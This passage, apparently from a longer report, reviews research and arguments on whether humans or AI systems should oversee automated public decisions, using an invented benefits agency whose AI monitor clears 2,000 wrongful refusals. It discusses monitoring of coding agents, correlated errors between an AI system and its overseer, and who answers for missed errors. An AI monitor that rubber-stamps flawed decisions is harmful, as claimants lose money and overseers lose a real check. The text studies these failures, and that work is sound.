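For *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin asked 294 people in the US to each rate 30 short vignettes about a computer program that made public decisions. The program chose which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where police would patrol, which health services patients would receive, or who would get parole. Respondents read that between 10% and 50% of the program's decisions had been wrong, and that the organisation had told citizens about the program, had hired a professional to oversee the decision, or had done neither. They used a slider to show how far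 they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to +100.

The average score was −26 when the organisation neither gave notice nor hired an overseer, −4 when it gave notice and +9 when it hired an overseer. Another 305 people rated the same kinds of decision made by humans alone at −9 on average, lower than the score for an algorithm with a human overseer.

The error rates varied too, so the overseer's effect can be compared with the effect of errors. Every additional ten percentage points of mistakes lowered respondents' ratings of the program's legitimacy by 10.8 points, and an overseer raised them by 11.1 points compared with notice alone. Adding an overseer therefore raised legitimacy about as much as cutting the error rate from 30% to 20%. Yet nothing in the vignettes suggested that the overseer had prevented any errors. Respondents may have assumed that the overseer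 would correct future mistakes, or they may simply have liked having somebody in charge. A single rating of legitimacy cannot distinguish between these reasons.

The overseer increased legitimacy most for high-stakes decisions, by 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, compared with a statistically insignificant 2 for potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted that an overseer would increase legitimacy less for important decisions than for minor ones.

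The same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, got a different result for companies. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), they surveyed people about programs that pick online ads or songs, take down videos, screen job applicants or settle insurance claims. Four of their nine surveys varied the oversight. Compared with notice alone, a hired professional lowered perceived legitimacy by 6.5 points in one survey and made no significant difference in the other three. The chance to appeal to a review board raised perceived legitimacy in two of the four.

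People may expect an overseer to serve citizens when a public authority employs it, but to serve the company when a company does. The difference could also come from the error rates, which only the vignettes about public decisions included. Someone who reads that a program keeps the wrong prisoner in jail 30% of the time can see why an overseer is needed. Neither study tested these explanations. The difference matters for AI-on-AI oversight because companies run most of the AI overseers described so far, while the evidence that a human overseer reassures people comes mainly from studies of government decisions.

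### How much involvement people ask for

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested whether people want a human to examine every case or are content to know that a human could step in. Each of the 1,598 participants in the US read about one of four degrees of delegation in three settings: deciding where to send police, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

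| Arrangement | Fairness: policing | Fairness: school admissions | Fairness: refugee placement | Fairness: all three | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human decides, and always analyses the case as well as seeing the algorithm's prediction | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human decides, but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
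| The algorithm decides, and no human can override it | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated a human who usually relies on the algorithm about as fair, overall, as a human who does all the work. They knew from the vignette that the first human would analyse only some of the cases. Even so, most of the benefit of having a human came from the human's work. A human who seldom checked added 0.20 points of fairness compared with an algorithm that nobody could override, and checking every case added another 0.36.

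All four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant did not rate even full automation as unfair. In policing, a human alone scored no higher than the algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people had lost trust in police officers after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. If so, human involvement reassures people only when they trust the humans involved.

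Expected accuracy partly explains these preferences. Participants expected a human who always checked the algorithm to be more accurate than a human without one, which accounted for much of that arrangement's advantage in fairness. They expected an algorithm on its own to be about as accurate as a human but still considered it less fair, so accuracy did not account for its low score.

Human involvement matters less when people weigh it against other features. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK on systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. Every system used AI. For visas, raising the human share of the decision from none to 75%, the highest share tested, made respondents 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Raising the algorithm's accuracy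 from 80% to 99% added 18 points, and removing the right to appeal took away 9. For parking permits that depended on an applicant's needs, where officials had wide discretion, a 75% human share made no detectable difference.

Horvath and colleagues had also expected that giving humans a larger share in the decisions would compensate for a system's faults, such as poor accuracy or secrecy about how the algorithm worked. They found little evidence of this. The one notable exception was that respondents minded expensive parking permits somewhat less when officials with little discretion made most of the decisions.

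The survey's wording may have understated how much human involvement adds to acceptance. Even at the lowest level of involvement, respondents read that "an administrator processes the application", with the algorithm making 100% of the decision, so they were never offered a system with no person in it. Few people can picture what 75% of a decision would be. The survey also dates from December 2019, when most respondents would have had much less experience of AI than they have now.

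Starke and Lünich's experiment on the EU budget isolates the effect of human involvement more cleanly, because every respondent saw the same budget whichever procedure had produced it. On a five-point scale, an AI system that decided alone scored about 0.35 points below politicians on both acceptance of the budget and throughput legitimacy. Both gaps disappeared when politicians chose among the system's suggestions. The gap in input legitimacy only roughly halved, from 0.49 points below the existing procedure to 0.26 below, and the existing procedure itself scored only 1.9 out of 5.

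Respondents also rated how well the budget would achieve goals such as protecting the environment. Their average rating was 3.15 when AI decided alone and 3.29 when politicians chose among its suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Involving politicians made the same budget more acceptable without making it look clearly more effective. Because voters can remove politicians from office, an appointed reviewer would probably do less for input legitimacy, though the experiment did not include one.

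One measure of acceptance can improve while another gets worse. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail administration. Compared with a description of officials doing the work, one that stressed the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points. Some descriptions added the risk that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its reasoning was opaque. Compared with human administration, adding any of these risks raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 5.4 and reduced trust.

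Wuttke and colleagues did not vary the role of a human reviewer, so their results can't show whether adding one would restore people's sense of control. The results do suggest that the reviewer would have to offer things like reasons and a real chance to contest the decision. An AI overseer could have the same mixed effect as the AI in this experiment. If the government announced that a second AI system had halved the errors in tax assessments, people might trust the assessments more but feel even less able to influence them.

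### When a reviewer improves results

A human reviewer can correct wrong decisions but can also overturn right ones. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a benefits system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 5% of the right ones removes 40 errors and adds 45, leaving 105. If the system improves until it gets only 10 cases wrong, the same reviewer removes 4 errors and adds about 50. The more accurate the system, the more careful its reviewer has to be to avoid adding more errors than they remove. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which a claimant might dispute. It also applies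 to an AI reviewer.

Reviewers can be less likely to correct a decision when they believe it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers from Greece, according to *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the research. They corrected overly generous marks at similar rates under both labels, but corrected overly harsh marks less often when they believed AI had given them. This increased the researchers' measure of unfairness in the final marks by 22%.

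That 22% is relative. In a hypothetical case, if teachers who reviewed a colleague's harsh marks left them 5 points too low on average, those who reviewed an AI's would leave them about 6 points too low. The AI label made the teachers' review less effective, but the review still had some value.

Teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human. This is a concern for appeals, because people appeal against harsh decisions. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, so recruiting reviewers who are comfortable with AI may not solve the problem. The experiment suggests that organisations might get better reviews by hiding the source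 of a decision from the reviewer, but it compared an AI label only with a human label, not with no label.

Doctors can also miss an AI's errors even when they see the evidence. The trade publication DHInsights reported on two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as either very or barely sensitive to a treatment. The doctors treated patients and saw who recovered. In the second experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people had been in an earlier study.

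In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as though they were statistically independent of their own information.

When an AI system and its AI overseer have correlated errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. An AI system then reports an equally strong finding. If it has detected something new, the odds rise to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, the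 chance is still 50%, and a radiologist who concludes 80% has counted the shadow twice. People who see an AI overseer approve an AI decision can make the same mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a human alone or to AI alone, not to a human assisted by AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, however, rated a human who uses an algorithm and always checks the case as both the fairest and the most accurate arrangement. Reading medical images differs from placing refugees, so the participants may have been right about the cases they considered. But the radiology results show that the most popular arrangement is not necessarily the most accurate, even when the humans are trained professionals.

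Warning reviewers that an AI can make errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who received a warning later reported detecting errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than finding the specific cases it got wrong, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often it erred. Participants who accepted the AI's biased advice more readily, and so made more errors themselves, also tended to find the AI more helpful. An organisation therefore can't judge its human review by asking the reviewers how well the system works.

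Overseers of AI agents have a harder job than most of these reviewers. The teachers had a piece of work and a mark to compare, while someone supervising a coding agent may have to follow a long series of commands, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's test of Claude Code is one of the few direct comparisons between human and AI overseers, and the AI classifier did much better than people. This suggests that replacing a person can improve protection, at least against dangers that a company knows how to plant in a test.

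### Dividing the cases between people and AI

People can still improve on an AI overseer's results if they handle the right cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, used an AI rater and human raters to verify text written by AI systems. Combining the two according to the AI rater's confidence gave better results than either alone.

This can work even if the AI is more accurate overall than human raters. Suppose an AI rater checks 1,000 statements and is confident about 700 of them. It rates 95% of those 700 correctly, but only 60% of the other 300. Human raters are correct 80% of the time on both groups.

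| Who rates the statements | Correct ratings out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Human raters only | 800 |
| AI rater only | 845 |
| AI rater when confident, human raters otherwise | 905 |

The people add 60 correct ratings by taking over the cases where the AI has low confidence. This gain depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. In this example, the AI also makes 35 confident mistakes that no person sees, so the operator would need to check a sample of the confident ratings too.

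*Human-AI Complementarity* also tested ways of helping the human raters. Showing them the AI's label, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In both this study and the radiology study, people had trouble combining an AI's verdict with their own judgment, and letting them reach their own conclusions on some cases was the more promising approach.

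The public might accept this division of labour. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a similar arrangement, in which a human usually relies on the algorithm and analyses only some cases, about as fair as a fully human procedure. But in their vignettes a human could reverse any decision. If the AI's confidence determines which cases humans see, an applicant wrongly refused a benefit by a confident system would reach a human only by appealing.

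### Reassurance without protection

In his influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Before adopting an algorithm, Green wanted agencies to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

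The experiments on acceptance and on performance can be combined into a similar argument:

1. Human involvement makes people more willing to accept an AI system.
2. Human reviewers often fail to catch the system's errors.
3. People accept the system because they expect the reviewer to catch its errors.
4. People may therefore accept a system because of protection that they do not have.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. If people wanted a human reviewer for some reason other than catching errors, a reviewer who missed errors would not be letting them down in the way the argument requires.

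The first premise, that human involvement increases acceptance, is true of many public decisions, but the effect is often modest. In the UK conjoint experiment, giving humans a large share in the decision increased acceptance less than half as much as giving people a right to appeal. Martin and Waldman's surveys did not support the premise for decisions made by companies, so a company that pays for a token reviewer to win people over may gain no acceptance.

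The second premise should define failure more precisely. Students were still better off with a teacher who corrected some harsh AI marks than with no teacher. The radiology experiment found that AI did not improve the average radiologist's performance, which does not show that radiologists would let a bad automated diagnosis through. On this evidence, an organisation can't assume that its reviewers reduce errors. It can test them with planted errors, as it would test an AI monitor, and check how many correct decisions they overturn.

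The third premise is only partly true. Expected accuracy helped explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred a human who checks every case, so those participants could be relying on protection they would not get. But expected accuracy did not explain why they considered full automation less fair. Similarly, in the EU budget experiment, politicians' involvement made the budget more acceptable without clearly improving how well people thought it would work.

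People may want a human to decide because a human has the standing to judge another person and can be held responsible for the judgment. Many people would want a jury to decide a murder trial even if they learned that juries make more mistakes than a computer, and that preference would not come from misunderstanding what they are getting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment in China, respondents also preferred that officials, rather than an AI system, answer for a welfare decision, although the differences were very small.

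The reply works only if the reviewer is actually responsible. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's vignettes, the human who seldom checked was still free to decide every case. A reviewer who has 20 seconds for each file, or whose manager discourages disagreement with the software, has that freedom formally but not in practice. If something goes wrong, such a reviewer may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. People who wanted someone responsible have then also been misled, about the reviewer's power rather than about accuracy. For this reason, it matters under some laws whether human involvement is meaningful, and Laux has proposed design principles for human oversight.

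People may value having a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, but an organisation that presents human review as a safeguard against mistakes still needs figures showing that it reduces them. A benefits office that tells claimants "a person checks every refusal", for example, implies that fewer wrongful refusals get through.

None of the experiments on acceptance told respondents how many errors the human would catch. Researchers could tell one group that the reviewer catches 10% of the system's errors and another that the reviewer catches 90%. If both groups accepted the system equally, people would seem to value the human for reasons other than accuracy. If acceptance was much lower in the 10% group, much of the reassurance in earlier experiments probably depended on respondents assuming that the human would catch many errors, which they had no way to check. Researchers have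 already begun to ask job seekers whether they value procedures such as appeals only for correcting errors. Two more groups, told that an AI reviewer catches 10% or 90% of the errors, would show whether a much higher catch rate can make up for the reviewer not being human.

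## Arguments over whether oversight must be human

Some people might reject an AI reviewer even if it caught 90% of errors, and they might have good reasons. Surveys can't show whether those reasons are good, because that is a question of normative legitimacy. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly argued about AI systems that make decisions about people, and their arguments need adapting before they apply to AI systems that check other AI systems.

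An invented case helps to test these arguments. A benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 50,000 claims a month. The system calculates monthly income by dividing each claimant's annual earnings by twelve. A hotel worker who earns $24,000 between April and September, and nothing for the rest of the year, therefore appears to earn $2,000 a month all winter. That is above the limit, so the system refuses the worker's January claim. It makes 2,000 wrongful refusals of this kind every month. An AI monitor checks whether each decision follows from the income on file, and it clears all 2,000 because they do.

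### Only machines can keep up

The argument for AI overseers starts from the amount of work.

1. Somebody or something must check what AI systems do.
2. People cannot check it at the speed, volume and complexity at which the systems work.
3. Other AI systems can.
4. If only one kind of overseer can do a necessary check, that kind should have the authority to do it.
5. AI systems should therefore oversee AI systems.

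The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni defended the first three premises in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a 2016 article in Communications of the ACM. They pointed out that AI systems keep learning after launch and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, are often opaque, and make many choices on their own. They proposed several kinds of "AI Guardians" to oversee them. An interrogator would find out why a company's drones kept crashing. A monitor would stop a self-driving car from copying other drivers and learning to speed. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about repeated hacks and, if the contractor did nothing, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. A guardian would not have to be more intelligent than the system it oversees, just as a circuit breaker reliably cuts the power even though it is far simpler than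 the wiring and appliances in a house.

Ten years later, the third premise is true of at least some tasks, such as blocking a coding agent's dangerous commands. The second premise is too broad. Etzioni and Etzioni thought that no human could say definitively why the drones crashed. Yet they also described how researchers found, without having to read every ad Google served, that it showed ads for high-paying executive jobs more often to users it classified as men.

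The benefits agency would not need to read every file either. Since 4% of its decisions are wrong, a person who read 100 at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). At two minutes each, this would take less than three and a half hours. The reader might miss the mistake, but anyone who asked where the $2,000 came from would discover the fault behind all 2,000 refusals. A sample of that size would almost never include one destructive command among a million harmless ones, so the scale argument is much stronger for rare, isolated harms than for a fault in a rule that the system applies to everyone.

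The fourth premise is the weakest, because being able to check something does not give anyone the right to check it. A retired tax inspector might be the only person on a street who could find the mistakes in the neighbours' tax returns, but still has no right to open their mail. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) discusses the same step in an argument for government by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it. The argument is that some outcomes are better than others and some people are better at recognising them, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold the power. Estlund objects that a procedure must also be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand.

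Defenders of AI overseers can reply that a check needs less authority than a decision. That is true of a monitor that only sends warnings to an official. The benefits monitor never refuses anybody, but it has real power if the agency closes a file once the monitor has cleared it, because the claimant then loses the chance of a second look. Etzioni and Etzioni did not want guardians to have the final say, and they did not want an enforcer to be "strong", but one that could suspend a contractor's clearance would have a lot of power.

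On the scale argument alone, the agency only needs a better monitor. It should test the monitor on claims with known answers, including some from seasonal workers, and fix whatever the monitor misses. If the objection is right, the agency, or the legislature that created the benefit, would also have to decide openly what happens to a claim after the monitor clears it.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

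Danaher worries about AI even when its decisions are good. An "algocracy", as Danaher uses the word, is a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. The people who run it may still be politicians and civil servants. Danaher's argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
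2. The more an authority relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher separates this from the more familiar worry that authorities collect people's data in secret. An agency could tell citizens exactly what data it holds and still reach decisions in a way that none of them could follow. Danaher's example of opacity comes from Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side and workers need the software's directions to find anything. The workers know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but Danaher thinks this is too little understanding when a state uses coercion. Citizens don't need to follow every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that produce a result.

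One reason Danaher gives for the second premise is that programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones, until hardly anyone can understand the whole. An AI monitor adds another layer. The hotel worker would have to understand two systems and how they interact to find out why the agency refused the January claim and why nobody noticed the mistake.

But a monitor could also make the first system easier to understand. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions a program that explains other programs' predictions, and argues that the best explanation of a machine's decision may often come from another machine. Whether the second premise holds for a monitor therefore depends on what the monitor produces. Returning only the word "cleared" adds to the opacity, but giving reasons may reduce it.

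The monitor's reports must also give reasons that help claimants spot mistakes. A report that the refusal "is consistent with a recorded monthly income of $2,000" would be easy to read but would hide the fault. If the report added that the system had divided the year's earnings by twelve, the hotel worker would probably see the problem. To meet Danaher's standard, the reports would have to state accurately the rule and figures behind each decision, and the agency would have to send them to claimants as well as to its own managers.

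Danaher doubts that human review can restore understanding, because a reviewer may be unable to follow the system. If only a few specialists can follow it, citizens have to trust the specialists' account of it, which leaves them ruled by experts instead of algorithms.

Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that affect them, which would be a kind of AI overseer that works for the claimant. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still control the data, that most people would depend on others to build their assistant, and that they might simply defer to it. The last objection draws on chess teams that combine a person and a computer. At the time, teams with the strongest human players were not the best, because those players were too inclined to overrule the computer. These objections are good reasons to doubt that an assistant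 would turn a claimant into an active participant in government. But the hotel worker has a smaller problem, which an assistant could solve by pointing out the division by twelve.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges the first premise, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For instance, a claimant who cannot learn why a claim failed cannot make much use of a right to appeal. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so opponents of algocracy need a new argument. But an agency that uses an algorithm still has its own duties, and it can fail to give a claimant reasons whatever tool it uses. If Volkov is right about opacity, the monitor's inner workings could stay opaque as long as claimants received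 proper reasons for refusals and could act on them.

### The right to a human decision

Some lawyers and legislators hold that people have a right to have another person decide their case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When the state makes a serious decision about people, they have a right to accuracy, a chance to take part, and a proper hearing for their reasons.
2. Only a human decision can provide these things.
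3. People therefore have a right to a human decision.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concentrates on the second premise. Huq argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people at tasks that both can perform. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The human judgment that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

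On participation, Huq questions whether a human decision-maker always shows people more respect. Someone who applies for welfare may have to discuss personal failings with a powerful stranger, who may rush the case or dislike the applicant. An impersonal program might be less humiliating. Huq suspects that what remains of the demand for a human is close to "an aesthetic preference" about how to deal with the state.

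Catherine Taylor's case is harder for Huq. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that human review can catch such mistakes, but warns that a general right to it might do more harm than good in the long run, partly because every extra step uses resources. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's common performance standards. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an article in The Regulatory Review, supports this approach and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade.

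Huq's alternative might not have helped the hotel worker. If nobody in the industry tests benefits systems on seasonal earnings, the agency's system could meet every common standard and still refuse the January claim. Huq says more work is needed on what the right would require.

Other scholars disagree about what follows from the weaknesses of human decision-makers. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people's bad decisions don't prove machines would do better, and that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq would partly agree, since he thinks machines should not make ethical judgments. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

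Even if people have this right, it may not apply to the oversight of machines. Huq notes that people design, train and test every machine-learning system, so a right to some human involvement would mean almost nothing. To have any content, the right must require human judgment after a machine "classifies a human actor", which a monitor does not do when it blocks a coding agent's command.

In the benefits case, the system classifies the hotel worker as too well paid, and the monitor classifies that decision as correct. A right to a human decision would apply to the refusal. An official could satisfy it by hearing the worker's appeal, but not by auditing the monitor once a year. The agency could therefore keep its AI monitor and still honour the right, as long as the worker could appeal after the monitor approved the refusal.

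Calls for human review seldom separate these tasks. Few of the 65 submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework addressed whether human review suits algorithmic decisions, and one asserted a right to have a person make the final decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* suggests that the submissions show a degree of "humanity-fetishism", treating human decision-makers as unique and special.

Only a couple of submissions discussed using an AI system for the review. The paper itself mentions legal scholar Marco Almada's proposal to have a trusted third party's algorithm review decisions automatically. The algorithm could check, without exposing trade secrets, whether a system had followed its rules. But in the benefits case the system did follow its rules, one of which was wrong. An independent reviewer of this kind would have cleared the refusals just as the agency's monitor did. A human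 or AI reviewer would need permission to question the rule in order to catch the fault.

### Judges who could be judged

Huq's critique has less force against an argument that doesn't depend on what human decisions achieve. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that the case for human judgment based on results "will wear thin as technology evolves". They offer a different one:

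1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. An AI system cannot be in the position of the person it judges.
3. AI systems should therefore not judge people, however accurate they become.

Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors know that they could one day be on trial themselves, and this makes their verdict an act of self-rule by equals. By the same reasoning, a benefits officer can decide the hotel worker's claim because the officer could also lose a job and need benefits, but an AI system cannot, because it will never need help paying rent.

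Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects to the first premise. On this view, reversible roles matter because they serve further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the purpose of having judges who could themselves be judged is to discourage careless or cruel rulings, other safeguards might do so equally well. This reply is weaker against people who value being judged by an equal for its own sake.

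In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already found mercy a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. Both positions can be true, since a legal system may need officials who can show mercy even if no claimant can demand it.

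Mercy makes no difference to the hotel worker, who needs only a correct calculation, but it matters to a claimant who missed a deadline because of a hospital stay when the rules allow no exceptions. If a sympathetic official accepted the late claim, a monitor that checks whether decisions follow the rules would flag an error. An agency that wants to leave room for mercy would therefore have to let officials overrule the monitor without proving that it had made a mistake.

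Role-reversibility seems irrelevant when an AI system oversees only another AI system, because the ideal concerns citizens who hold power over one another, and neither system is a citizen. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands comes close to this, since the monitor's developer could have another monitor check it in the same way, but that doesn't make the arrangement more democratic. Role-reversibility becomes relevant again when the monitor's verdict decides what happens to a person, as it does if the agency closes every file that the monitor clears. To satisfy the ideal, the agency would have to give somebody who could one day need the benefit the power to reopen those files.

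### Who checks the last checker

The question of who audits the auditor, which Shark calls the infinite regress problem, leads Shark to conclude that human judgment must remain the final arbiter. In full, the argument is:

1. Every overseer can fail, so every overseer needs an overseer.
2. Adding another AI overseer only makes the chain longer.
3. The chain has to end somewhere.
4. It must therefore end with people.

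Human reviewers, like AI reviewers, miss errors and sometimes add new ones, so a person at the end of a chain of oversight needs checking as much as a machine does. The fact that AI reviewers make mistakes therefore does not show that the chain must end with people. Anyone who wants it to has to explain what people contribute besides another check.

Etzioni and Etzioni want people to have the ultimate say over both operating systems and guardians, and they want all these systems to have an off switch. R Street Institute's *Experts*, an article on the ethics of AI in medicine, quotes Etzioni as calling such a switch "the best we can hope for". But an off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. The benefits monitor reports every month that it has found no errors, which gives the agency a reason to leave both systems running.

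Human institutions avoid both an endless chain of overseers and the need for an infallible final one by having different bodies check one another in a loop. An audit office examines a ministry, a parliament questions the audit office, courts can overrule the ministry, and voters can replace the parliament. Any of these bodies can fail, but office-holders who fail badly enough can lose their posts.

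Two AI monitors from different companies could check each other, and each would probably catch some of the other's mistakes, though both might fail on the same cases. An agency could also replace a monitor far more easily than a government can remove a judge. But the monitors could not provide somebody with both the power to replace them and a reason to do so. The regress argument therefore supports requiring that people be able to remove an overseer and have independent ways of learning that it has failed. It does not support the usual conclusion that people must carry out the last check themselves.

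Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows what can happen when people review individual cases but cannot correct the system. As *Conceptualising Contestability* recounts, the government used an automated system for four years to match welfare payments with tax returns and demand repayment. The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but the government used its letters to press people to disprove it. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using the system. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action.

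In that case, the final overseers were people, and they gave the right answer. But a tribunal ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and many people never appealed. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that the paper cites, governments have also used the existence of appeals as a reason to resist further oversight.

In the benefits case, the agency would therefore need both a human reviewer above the monitor and a rule for when individual mistakes require action across the whole system. For example, if officials overturned three refusals for the same reason, the agency might have to stop all similar refusals until an outside body had examined the cause. The hotel worker's successful appeal would then also help claimants who never appealed.

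### Who answers for a missed error

People often object to an AI overseer because nobody can punish it.

1. When oversight fails and people suffer, someone must explain the failure and face the consequences.
2. An AI system cannot face consequences.
3. An AI system therefore cannot answer for a failure of oversight.
4. People must therefore do the overseeing.

The first three steps are sound. A developer can retrain a monitor or switch it off, but that doesn't compensate claimants. The fourth step depends on an unstated premise, that whoever does the checking must also be responsible for it. In other settings, responsibility often falls on someone other than whoever or whatever did the checking. A bakery is responsible for selling underweight loaves even if a faulty scale weighed them, but that isn't a reason for bakers to judge the weight of bread by hand.

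Etzioni and Etzioni reason in the opposite direction. They argue that because the people who build and use AI systems will be held responsible for them, those people should have final authority over how the systems work and how guardians oversee them. *Conceptualising Contestability* quotes a similar point from a group of academics who wrote to the Australian government and wanted accountability to fall on "the people or institutions with the power to do something about the problem".

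Responsibility for a decision can easily be separated from the power to make it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if satisfied, sign and issue the decision. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

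The referee is the overseer here, and the signature shows who is responsible for the ruling. But five minutes may not be enough to read the transcript of a disputed hearing, which could make the referee another moral crumple zone. The plan also has the state's employment department investigate when the referee disagrees with the tool, but not when the referee wrongly agrees with it. The benefits monitor has the same weakness, since its wrong approvals look exactly like its right ones.

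An AI overseer can also make it harder to say who is responsible. When the 2,000 refusals come to light, the company that built the benefits system can say that the monitor cleared every one. The company that built the monitor can say that its contract only required it to check decisions against the income on file. The agency can say that it bought two systems to avoid such mistakes. All three statements are true, so it is unclear who is responsible for leaving the hotel worker without money for January.

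To prevent this, the agency would have to name in advance one official who answers for both systems. That official would need the power to suspend them, access to the rules they apply, and a budget to repay claimants. The AI monitor could still do the checks.

Ministers already answer for millions of decisions that they never read, and few people think this makes the decisions illegitimate. This weakens the objection that an official's responsibility for an AI monitor is hollow because the official did not make the checks. But a minister can ask the civil servant who handled a case what they looked at and why they approved it. The official in charge of an AI monitor needs something equivalent, such as a record of what the monitor examined in each case and what it did not. In the benefits case, such a record would have shown that the monitor never checked when the hotel worker had earned the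 money.

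## Laws that require a person to review automated decisions

For some decisions, legislators in Europe and the United States have already settled part of this argument by requiring a person to take part when software decides something important about someone, or to be available afterwards. An arrangement that breaks these laws is not legally valid. Most of the laws deal with AI systems that make decisions rather than those that oversee other AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to regulating AI-on-AI oversight, because it covers complaints about content moderation, where a second AI system might review the first one's decision. The other laws affect AI overseers less directly, because a second AI system does not count as the human involvement that any of them require.

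The table compares seven sets of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. In the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses it.

| Law | Who reviews, and when | Competence and power | May AI help the person? | May AI replace the person? | Status in December 2026 |
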